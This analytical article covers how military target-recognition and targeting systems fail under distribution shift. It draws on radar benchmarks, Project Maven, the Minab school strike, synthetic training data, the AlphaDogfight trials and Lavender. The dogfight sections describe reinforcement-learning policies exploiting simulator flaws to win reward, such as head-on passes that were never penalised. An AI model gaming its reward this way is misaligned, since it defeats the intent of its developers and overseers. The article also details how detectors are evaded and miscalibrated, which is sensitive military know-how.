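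In 2025, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology published ATRNet-STAR, a collection meant to replace MSTAR. A drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, a sandstone area and bare soil, at four depression angles and in two radio bands. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The 97,375 separate images are still almost seven times as many as MSTAR has. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which presents a new recognition method, adopted ATRNet-STAR on the grounds that MSTAR is too small and its conditions too ideal.

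Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers. The table compares two of them, ConvNeXt and SARATR-X, and its last column gives the highest score among all ten in each test. SARATR-X is a "foundation model" that learned general features from about 180,000 radar images before being trained on this task. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Difference between training and test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
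|---|---|---|---|
| None intended (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radio band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: 15° to steeper views | 43.1% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Scene: open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| Azimuth: one sixth of the circle to the rest | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |

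The top three rows probably overstate how well the classifiers perform. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates, as Shaya notes, and a random split can put one in the training set and the next in the test set. The band and polarisation tests use the same scenes for training and testing, so a classifier can still rely on the background.

Conditions during the collection were also milder than in a war. The vehicles stood apart from one another, and the drone flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. These percentages show that methods with near-perfect scores on familiar scenes can lose most of their accuracy in new ones, but they do not predict how well a classifier would recognise tanks.

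### When the background becomes a handicap

Shaya also ran the background experiment on ATRNet-STAR. In the random split, ConvNeXt identified 63.3% of the vehicles from the background alone. A network that received only the outline of the hole left by the vehicle scored 5.2%. The hole's position varies because the vehicles are not always centred, but this result rules it out as the main explanation for ConvNeXt's score.

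Shaya then trained networks on the open scenes and tested them on the cluttered ones. ConvNeXt scored 22.8% on complete images, 30.8% when everything outside a square around the vehicle was blacked out, and 6.9% on background alone. The complete images contained everything in the blacked-out ones, so the extra background had misled the network. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) had already found a similar effect on MSTAR, where two networks became less accurate as the crop included more background.

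The shortcut explains only part of the failure. The network trained on cropped images scored 94.7% on new images from its training scenes but still lost 64 percentage points in new scenes. Some background remained in the crops, which were 80 pixels square, while a typical vehicle's box was only 45 pixels wide, so around two thirds of the visible area could be ground. A tighter crop might recover more accuracy, but it would not undo the changes that buildings and trees make to the vehicle's own image by blocking some of its echoes and adding others.

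Training on more radar images did not solve the problem either. On MSTAR, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1% on complete images, but SARATR-X identified 79.2% of vehicles from the background alone, compared with 73.3% for ConvNeXt. In the new scenes, Shaya measured 16.8% for SARATR-X and 22.8% for ConvNeXt, while Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead. The ranking seems to depend on how researchers train the two models. Both score far lower in the new scenes than in familiar ones.

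### Missing angles and missing vehicles

Shaya also measured how accuracy depends on the viewing angle, training each network on 230 images per vehicle type, however many angles they covered. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. In tests at 45°, a network trained at 30° scored 71.0%, while one trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9% because half of its images came from 15°, the less useful angle.

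Adding training images from one angle may not help a classifier much at a very different angle. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on almost three times as many images as Shaya did, all at 15°. They got 63.2% at 30°, compared with Shaya's 54.6%, but at 60° the two results were almost the same, 21.3% and 22.4%. Their training methods differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A real library of target images is likely to cover some vehicles better than others. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on images of all 40 types at 15° but of only 30 types at 60°, then tested them at 60°. They correctly identified 9.0% of the images of the ten missing types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. They labelled 89.5% of the images of missing types as one of the other 30, whereas uniform guessing would have done so 75% of the time. The networks seem to have learned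 that a steep view shows one of the 30 types in their training images at that angle.

This could be dangerous in a weapon whose library has good coverage of enemy tanks but few steep views of civilian lorries. It might classify the lorries as tanks more often than if the library had no steep views at all. A test on well-covered types would not reveal the problem, since the networks recognised 68.6% of those at 60°. Shaya calls the errors confident but reports only the winning category, not its confidence score, so it is unclear how many errors a high confidence threshold would stop.

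Shaya proposes a safeguard based on the aircraft's known viewing angle. The software would compare this angle with that of the nearest library image for each candidate type and refer the case to an analyst if the gap was large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to consult, so it would have to hold its fire. Simulated radar images might fill some of the gaps in the library, although they still differ from measured ones. There is no equally simple measure of how far a new scene differs from the training scenes, and in new scenes the best of the ten classifiers still gets two vehicles in three wrong.

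## Project Maven and other American target-recognition trials

Anyone can obtain the MSTAR images and repeat the experiments on them. The American military has also tested target recognition on its own sensors, sometimes in war, but it has published little about how it ran these trials. Most of what outsiders know comes from officers' remarks and journalists' interviews, which tend to give a percentage without the number of images it is based on.

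### A missile detector at a new angle

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an experimental target-recognition program that did well under ideal conditions and badly after a small change. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the second sensor's data, although its confidence was 90%. He attributed the errors to the training data rather than the algorithm.

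Air Force Times dates the episode to 2021 and reports that the program scored 25% "in real conditions". But Simpson himself mentioned only a switch to another sensor's data, which could have happened entirely in a laboratory.

The angle may not explain the whole drop, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed too. But a change of angle can certainly cause a drop this large. In Shaya's radar experiments, networks trained on shallow views at 15° were right only 22.4% of the time at 60°.

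Simpson did not say how many images the test used or how many categories the program had to choose from. An accuracy of 25% would be worse than guessing between two equally common categories, but ten times better than guessing among forty. It is also unclear whether the errors were missed missiles, false alarms or missiles of the wrong type.

### Miscalibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For every score c, this means

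P(correct | score = c) = c

The Air Force program's confidence scores were badly miscalibrated. An operator who trusted them would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications, but the program would make 75.

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 detections, chosen so that the bottom row roughly matches Simpson's numbers. The figures are based on reading "90 percent" as the average score, although Simpson may have meant that the program gave a high score to 90 percent of its answers.

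| Average score | Detections | Correct in the familiar view | Correct in the new view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 752 (94%) | 208 (26%) |
| 0.70 | 200 | 144 (72%) | 42 (21%) |
| 0.90 (all detections) | 1,000 | 896 (90%) | 250 (25%) |

Engineers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They group the detections by score, measure the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

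ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

This gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 1.2 percentage points, in the familiar view and 65 points in the new one. Raising the threshold barely helps, because the scores no longer separate correct detections from incorrect ones. Discarding every detection that scores below 0.9 raises the share that are correct only from 25% to 26%, so a weapon that fired only above that threshold would still be wrong about three times in four.

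High scores on unfamiliar images are not surprising, because training does nothing to lower the scores for views that the recorded examples lack. Developers can correct a classifier's scores afterwards by dividing its raw numbers by a constant T before they calculate the scores:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above one makes the scores less extreme. Developers choose T using validation data. If those data show only the familiar view, where the scores are already about right, T will be close to one and the scores in the new view will stay too high. With data from the new view, developers could find a better T, and the weapon would hold its fire more often. Its accuracy would remain at 25%, because dividing every raw number by T does not change which one is highest.

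The training data are hard to collect because Chinese or Russian missiles are difficult to photograph from every side. The Defense One report cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who traces brittleness to training sets with too many images from one angle and too few from others.

### Maven in Somalia

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017. According to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, its first purpose was to sort the video that drones collected in the fight against ISIS and al-Qaeda, because there were far too few analysts to watch it. The software reached the field that December. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* called this the US military's first use of an advanced AI system on the battlefield.

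Project Maven went badly at first, according to Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, and during one raid it picked out a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

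Kraus does not say that retraining on local footage improved the software. The contractor may equally have changed the settings or taught the troops how to use it.

Maven's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was below 50%. Recall is the share of the people and vehicles present that the software finds. Nobody has published Maven's recall in Somalia, but the software evidently found some people whom the screeners overlooked, such as the person in the bushes. It may therefore be useful to an analyst who has time to dismiss the wrong detections, but an autonomous weapon that attacked on the same detections would be wrong more often than right.

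### Tanks in snow

In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether Maven could help direct artillery and missiles. The first exercise was easy. According to C4ISRNET, an algorithm had to use commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank in the open on an American base. Two years later, the corps was using Maven to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, and Kraus reports that it sent 267 on the busiest day.

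The best-known performance figures come from this period. Soldiers correctly identified a tank in various kinds of images 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so closer to 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, attributes these figures to Bloomberg.

If the training images contained little snow, that would explain the software's lower accuracy in snow, but these numbers do not establish the cause. Snow also hides tracks and outlines, so the soldiers may have done worse in it too, but York gives no separate figure for their accuracy in snow. It is also unclear whether the 60% includes the snowy images. If it does, and they made up a fifth of the test, the software's accuracy on the other images would be 67.5%.

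A reader also needs to know the number of images to tell whether the soldiers were slightly better or far better than the software. If each had to identify 50 tanks in separate sets of images, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point gap would run from about 7 to 41 points. With 500 tanks each, it would run from about 19 to 29.

The figures also do not show that Maven had improved since Somalia, because "correctly identify a tank" sounds like recall and the Somali figure describes precision. A detector could find 60% of tanks and still mark many lorries as tanks.

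### Maven's current role

Maven has since expanded beyond video detection. The Maven Smart System, built mainly on software from the American company Palantir, combines sensor data, maps and detection algorithms, and carries a proposed target through the chain of command until someone approves the strike. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, classifies it as a decision-support system. Kraus reports that all the US armed services now use it, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an Army account of a recent exercise published by DVIDS, calls Maven a "digital spotter" that flags enemy vehicles in thousands of hours of video.

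The system was also central to the American war on Iran in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. No accuracy figures newer than the tank comparison appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's current detectors still lose half their accuracy in snow. They may well be much better, given how far image recognition has advanced since then.

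### Eight Marines and a robot

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested whether Marines could evade a system that its Squad X programme was developing to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to reach the robot that carried the sensor and touch it without being detected, and the system detected none of them.

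The Marines evaded the system by moving in ways that people seldom do, or by hiding behind ordinary objects. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) mentions that two of them were audibly giggling as they approached. A human sentry would have had little trouble detecting them, but the system had learned from images of people walking. This is a case of covariate shift, which the Marines caused on purpose. They looked different from the people in the training images, but the correct label was still "person".

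Eight attempts are too few for a precise estimate of the detection rate. A detector that caught three in ten such approaches would still miss eight in a row about 6% of the time. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts. The accounts give neither the detection rate for Marines who simply walked towards the system on the seventh day nor the number of false alarms. Without these figures, it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the Marines' behaviour.

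Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. His more general point still applies. A military's opponents keep adapting, so there will always be cases that the training data lack. The trial also matters for weapons that check for people near a target before they strike. Civilians under fire crouch, crawl and carry bundles, and a detector trained only on people walking upright might miss them even though they were not trying to deceive it.

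### A school in an old target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and officials intend to withhold it until after the US midterms at the earliest, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public account therefore rests largely on unnamed officials, who agree that old data led to the strike.

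The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives the most detailed account of the strike. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances had separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* adds that Central Command used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Just Security gives the same explanation in its summary of the preliminary inquiry.

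The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is puzzling because, judging by commercial images, pictures of that age should have shown the walls and the pitch.

A stale target record is a different fault from a classifier's error, which consists of assigning a sensor reading to the wrong category. In Minab, people had assigned the category years earlier, it had since become false, and the missiles flew to the listed location. No published account suggests that a program examined a current image of the school and labelled it a barracks. The case resembles concept drift because the correct label for the same place had changed, but retraining a detector would not have corrected the database.

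Central Command entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes a map that outlines potential targets in yellow and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A school that the database lists as a Revolutionary Guard facility would presumably not be outlined in blue. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are correct, some staff relied on Maven for a check it was not designed to make.

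### Can retraining and human checks correct these failures?

The usual reply to such cases is that trials exist to expose weaknesses so that developers can fix them, and that people can catch the remaining errors. Maven partly supports this. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed and told the developers, who improved its performance across weather conditions. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, and operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, argues for keeping the uses of AI narrow, so that operators have a good idea of what results to expect and can second-guess them.

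These repairs began when somebody noticed the problem. Soldiers can notice that a detector fails in bad weather if they can see the tanks themselves. The failure of the Air Force's program would have been harder to notice in the field, where an operator who could not identify the missile independently would have seen only a score of about 0.9. Retraining on overhead images would probably have helped with that view, if the Air Force could collect enough of them. Retraining the DARPA system on the Marines' tricks would not have stopped the next group from inventing others. A repair can also come too late, since a full 90-day cycle lasts about as long as a winter.

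Human checks work better against false alarms than against missed objects. If 100 tanks stand in the snow and the software finds 30, a soldier who reviews only its detections can remove lorries mislabelled as tanks but never learns of the other 70 tanks. The Marines likewise produced no detection for anyone to review. To catch such misses, people would have to go through the original images, which is the work Maven was meant to save them.

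Operators would also need time to check the algorithm's detections. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, and that Army leaders hope for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer quoted by Kraus described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may be reasonable when the detections are nearly always right, but it is a weak check when they are less reliable.

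The human checks in the targeting process failed before the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, cutting Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site, though the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

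Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a simpler check, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Either check could plausibly have flagged a school that had operated openly for years. But if the CNN sources are right, the platform already had warnings, and another would help only if officers had to resolve it before the strike could go ahead.

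Maven's operators could switch off a failing algorithm because the rest of the targeting process worked without it. Once an autonomous weapon is in flight, there may be nobody who can do this. The weapon would then depend on its own confidence scores. In the Air Force's test, the program's confidence scores were around 90% when it was right a quarter of the time.

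## Target detectors and air-combat software trained in simulation

The Air Force's missile detector failed on views from almost overhead, and the obvious remedy was to train it on more of them. Developers who lack such images can make synthetic data, which are training examples from a simulator or an image generator instead of a sensor. They can also train software to fly a fighter in a simulator, which generates the opponents and determines who wins.

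Militaries have several reasons to train target detectors on simulated data. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024), from the Dutch applied research institute TNO, cites the scarcity and secrecy of military data. It adds that targets change their appearance with new technology or doctrine, so even a large collection may not suit the next mission. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024), an American study, points out that driving a military's own vehicles into varied terrain to photograph them could reveal its intentions. Drones already collect many images, but *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer for UNIDIR, notes that steep views from a high-flying drone may be largely irrelevant to one that flies low.

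### From a 3D model to a labelled image

TNO's researchers placed three-dimensional models of vehicles inside 360-degree pictures of landscapes, which the software wraps around each model as a sphere. A light source in the picture, usually the sun, lights the vehicle, and a virtual camera photographs it from different distances and directions. Because the vehicle's type and position are already known, the software can label each image and draw a box around the vehicle automatically.

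Image generators, by contrast, make pictures from written descriptions. One type, the diffusion model, learns to remove noise that developers have added to pictures, and can then turn noise into a new picture that fits a description. The American researchers had ChatGPT write about 1,000 descriptions, such as a tank crossing a river in a jungle, and fed them to a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion. They discarded pictures with obvious errors, such as those with no tank, and labelled the rest with the help of annotation software. They kept some pictures with minor errors, including tanks without a main gun, so a detector trained on them could learn to classify vehicles without a main gun as tanks.

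### TNO's vehicle detector

TNO first trained a detector on four types of vehicle: a scout car, an armoured personnel carrier, a howitzer and a lorry. The full training set had 800 simulated images of each, with 100 landscapes, distances from 10 to 100 metres, all horizontal viewing angles, and several paint schemes and equipment configurations. TNO then reduced one kind of variation at a time, for example by using four landscapes or four viewing angles. Every reduction made the detector worse on real photographs.

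They then moved to 15 types, again with 800 simulated images of each, and tested the detector on 449 real photographs from the internet. The score was mean average precision (mAP), which counts a detection as correct only if the detector names the right type and its box fits the vehicle well enough. The measure of fit is the intersection over union:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area they cover

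A box of the right size that is a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.5, which is the minimum in the American study. For one vehicle type, average precision summarises the trade-off between missed vehicles and wrong detections across all confidence thresholds as

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the precision when the detector finds a share r of the vehicles. The mAP is the mean over all types, and a perfect detector scores 1. It is not the share of detections that are correct at the single threshold a weapon would use.

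| Real photographs per type | Real photographs in total | Simulated images | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 30 | 12,000 | 0.559 |
| 24 | 360 | 12,000 | 0.762 |

Adding thirty photographs raised the score by 0.22. The detector in the first row had also learned from photographs as well as simulation, because it started from a network trained to recognise everyday objects in them. Heslinga and colleagues considered 0.34 too low for practical use. Simulated images still helped when the researchers added more real ones, though the benefit shrank, and varied simulations still worked better than uniform ones.

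Heslinga and colleagues think the real photographs supplied important details that the simulation lacked. Another possible explanation is that a detector trained only on simulated images could learn a shortcut. The vehicles in those images are computer-generated but the landscapes behind them are usually photographs, so the detector could find a vehicle by looking for the computer-generated part. This shortcut would fail on real photographs, so including even a few in the training set would discourage it. The gap did not close completely. In the best detector in the table, the network's internal features still clearly separated simulated images from real ones.

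The test also differs from a battlefield. The photographs were of military vehicles, so the scores are little help in estimating how often the detector would mistake a civilian lorry for one. The vehicles the researchers name, such as the Leopard 2 and the M1 Abrams, are Western, and good 3D models and photographs of them are relatively easy to find. For a new enemy vehicle, developers might have only a poor model and not have 24 photographs to make up for it.

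The American study found a similar pattern with tanks seen from above. Its 508 real training images came mostly from the war in Ukraine, and its synthetic ones came from either Stable Diffusion or a video-game engine. Training on synthetic images alone gave poor results on 183 real test images. Adding one kind of synthetic image to the real ones gave an mAP of 0.700, and adding the other gave 0.719, roughly 10% better than real images alone. Training on synthetic images first and real ones second worked almost as well as mixing them, but the reverse order brought no significant improvement, apparently because the network adjusted to the look of the synthetic tanks.

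### Sonar and simulated tests

TNO's sonar experiments suggest that the gap between performance on simulated and real objects depends partly on the form of the data a classifier uses. The researchers simulated echoes from two dummy bombs on or under the seabed, inserted them into real sonar recordings and trained a classifier to distinguish them from real clutter. When the classifier used sonar images, it did almost as well on 87 recordings of the actual dummies as on simulated ones. When it used a chart of how strongly each object echoed at different frequencies and angles, its performance on the actual dummies dropped substantially.

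Heslinga and colleagues observe that the images contain less noise than the charts. A classifier could also have learned to recognise signs of simulation, since every target in the training data was simulated and all the clutter was real. These signs might be easier to pick up in the charts.

Developers would also like to test detectors on simulated images, so that they don't have to collect restricted operational data. Experiments with real driving images and simulated versions of them suggest that a detector's score on the simulated images can approximate its score on the real ones. However, without real images for comparison, it is hard to judge whether a simulation is accurate enough, and a military that has suitable real images could test on those instead.

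### Learning to dogfight

DARPA used simulation to train software for close combat between fighter aircraft. In its AlphaDogfight Trials, a forerunner of the Air Combat Evolution programme, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, written for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulation environment. In the August 2020 final, the program from Heron Systems, a small company, won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger".

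DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the same score and quotes the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, as saying that the software won "in this limited environment". DARPA dates the first trial to October 2019, while DeMay and colleagues date it to November.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually improves its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

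J(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. The simulated fights replace labelled examples, so a program trained on them cannot learn about anything the simulator leaves out. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Heron's program trained for about five weeks against 102 other programs and learned from at least four billion examples.

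The simulator left out a good deal. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's program, which finished second. The programs received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without sensor noise. They had no gun to fire either. An aircraft caused damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of where its nose pointed. The damage per second at distance d was

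D(d) = (3000 − d) / 2500

so it accumulated four times as fast at 1,000 feet as at 2,500.

At 1,000 feet, one degree corresponds to about 17 feet, so if a sensor placed the opponent 30 feet to one side of its true position, a program that aimed exactly at the reported position would miss by 1.7 degrees and do no damage. Tiny numerical differences could also affect a fight. Lockheed Martin's team found that the same network's outputs differed by about one millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions per second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

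### Why the programs attacked head-on

DeMay and colleagues attribute much of Heron's success to accurate gun attacks from the front. American training rules forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or taking nearly head-on shots. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft in the final routinely broke them. Banger said his training had made him reluctant to fly so close or take such shots, and that the program exploited this.

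The Center for Public Integrity explains that the distance rule prevents collisions and is also useful in combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and ruin the engine. If two aircraft approach head-on at 400 knots each, they cross the whole damage zone in under two seconds and meet less than half a second later. In the simulator Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft could lose only by taking too much gun damage or descending below 1,000 feet, so there was no penalty for flying through debris.

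Lockheed Martin's rewards show how this affects what a program learns. Its program switched between three policies. One tried to get behind the opponent and received a penalty for getting too close during the chase, which was meant to stop it from overshooting. The other two were "shooters", whose reward at each step was

r = −(θ/180)^(4/9) + r_hit + r_taken + r_low

where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent, r_hit rewards having the opponent in the damage zone, and r_taken and r_low are penalties for being in the opponent's zone and for flying too low. Nothing in this formula rewards an attack from behind. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters therefore learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Heron designed its own rewards, so the formula does not directly explain its tactics, but its program fought under the same simulator rules.

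The programs could learn limits that the simulator did enforce. Heron's developers told Aviation Week that their early programs broke the altitude limit in almost half of defensive situations. The developers worked on this before the final, and when Banger took the last fight down to the limit, their program stayed above it.

Whether head-on attacks are a fault depends on the purpose. Training rules do not apply in combat, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot at a real enemy. A military might accept losing a cheap drone to debris in exchange for destroying an enemy fighter. But the programs' attacks did not reflect that trade-off, because the simulator never penalized them for losing an aircraft to debris.

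### Flying the X-62A

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the software had to stay within real airspace boundaries on these flights, but its opponents were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the next step, close combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. Flying magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* dates the first such fight to September 2023.

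The safety rules that the simulator had lacked mattered once the software flew a real aircraft, the X-62A. Valpiani, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. Two pilots sat in the X-62A in case something went wrong. Flying magazine reports that the software followed all the training rules and came as close as 2,000 feet to the other aircraft, four times the minimum distance in those rules.

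Developers can train a policy to follow such a rule by penalizing violations in its reward. The penalty must outweigh what the policy gains by breaking the rule, and even then the policy may break it in situations that were rare in training. A separate program that blocks dangerous commands does not depend on the policy's rewards, but it needs the other aircraft's position.

Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Flying magazine adds that engineers made updates overnight and flew them the next morning. The total suggests that the software still needed a lot of work after winning simulated fights, though it does not show how much of that work corrected errors in the simulator.

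The test flights also kept some of the simulator's simplifications. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. In its follow-on programme, AI Reinforcements, DARPA plans to study combat between several aircraft with incomplete and uncertain information. The Air Force plans to use F-16s in their operational configuration as test aircraft in its VENOM programme.

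### Missing images and wrong rules

A simulator can mislead a detector and a control policy in different ways. A detector has no control over which images it receives. If the simulator never produced smoke, and smoke covers 1% of the vehicles on a battlefield, the omission can affect at most about 1% of them. A policy influences which situations it encounters, so it can seek out the very ones that the simulator gets wrong. The expected reward in the simulator can be written as

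J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is how much the simulator overestimates policy π. Training looks for a high J_sim, and a policy can achieve this by being good or by having a large e.

Suppose attacking from behind is worth 0.6 both in the simulator and in reality, while a head-on attack is worth 0.9 in the simulator but only 0.3 in reality, because of collisions and debris. Training will favour the head-on attack, even if the simulator models every other manoeuvre accurately. More training in the same simulator will only make the policy better at attacking head-on.

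A detector can also exploit a simulator's flaws during training if computer-generated vehicles have telltale edges or textures. Thirty real photographs helped TNO's detector considerably, but the same number of real dogfight recordings would help a policy much less if no pilot in them had tried a head-on pass, because they would not show the result of that manoeuvre. Developers instead have to correct the rule, retrain the policy and check whether it exploits another flaw.

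### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation is still attractive because it can produce examples that are rare in reality. Deng mentions people stranded on roofs during a flood, whom a rescue drone should recognise but seldom encounters. Developers can also change one condition at a time to find out where a detector fails. Deng describes US Army researchers whose classifier, trained on ground-level images, did worse as the camera moved overhead. Simulated images from many angles could expose such a weakness before anyone relied on the classifier.

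Simulation also lets developers balance a training set, for example by producing as many tanks as lorries. This helps a classifier learn both, but it creates the label shift described earlier. If its score for "tank" is 0.99 and only one vehicle in a thousand on a road is a tank, developers should correct the odds:

99 × (1/999) ≈ 0.10

This corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The correction assumes that the scores were accurate on the balanced set and that somebody knows how common tanks are on that road.

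Another advantage is that allies may be able to share synthetic images when the originals are too secret to share. Deng cautions, however, that diffusion models protect privacy less well than other image generators, so one trained on secret photographs might reveal parts of them. Enemies can also tamper with synthetic data, although Deng considers this less likely than with data collected in places a military does not control.

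The main limit is that designers simulate only what they think of and have the resources to simulate. The American researchers knew about smoke but lacked the labour and computing power to add it to detailed scenes. TNO's team acknowledges that it may have missed important kinds of variation. Deliberately unrealistic scenes can help, because a detector trained on strange colours and lighting may cope better with conditions nobody predicted.

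Simulated opponents can also surprise their designers. A program rewarded for sneaking past a detector might discover tricks like those Marines used to evade DARPA's system for detecting people. But it could hide in a cardboard box, as Marines did, only if the simulator included a box and allowed the program to pick it up.

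## Lavender, the Gospel and the labelling of targets

Lavender and the Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Lavender ranks people, and the Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets. People approve the attacks, and aircraft, artillery or ground troops carry them out. The two systems are relevant because published reports describe how the military chose their training examples, and such details rarely become known for any targeting system. Intelligence staff who label a person as a militant may be wrong and may disagree about what the label means, whereas a simulator can label a tank correctly because its designers put the tank there.

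### Scoring people by resemblance

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives, then looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and people above a threshold became potential targets.

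A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists characteristics that a machine could use to identify targets, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. The book does not mention Lavender, so that system may not use these characteristics.

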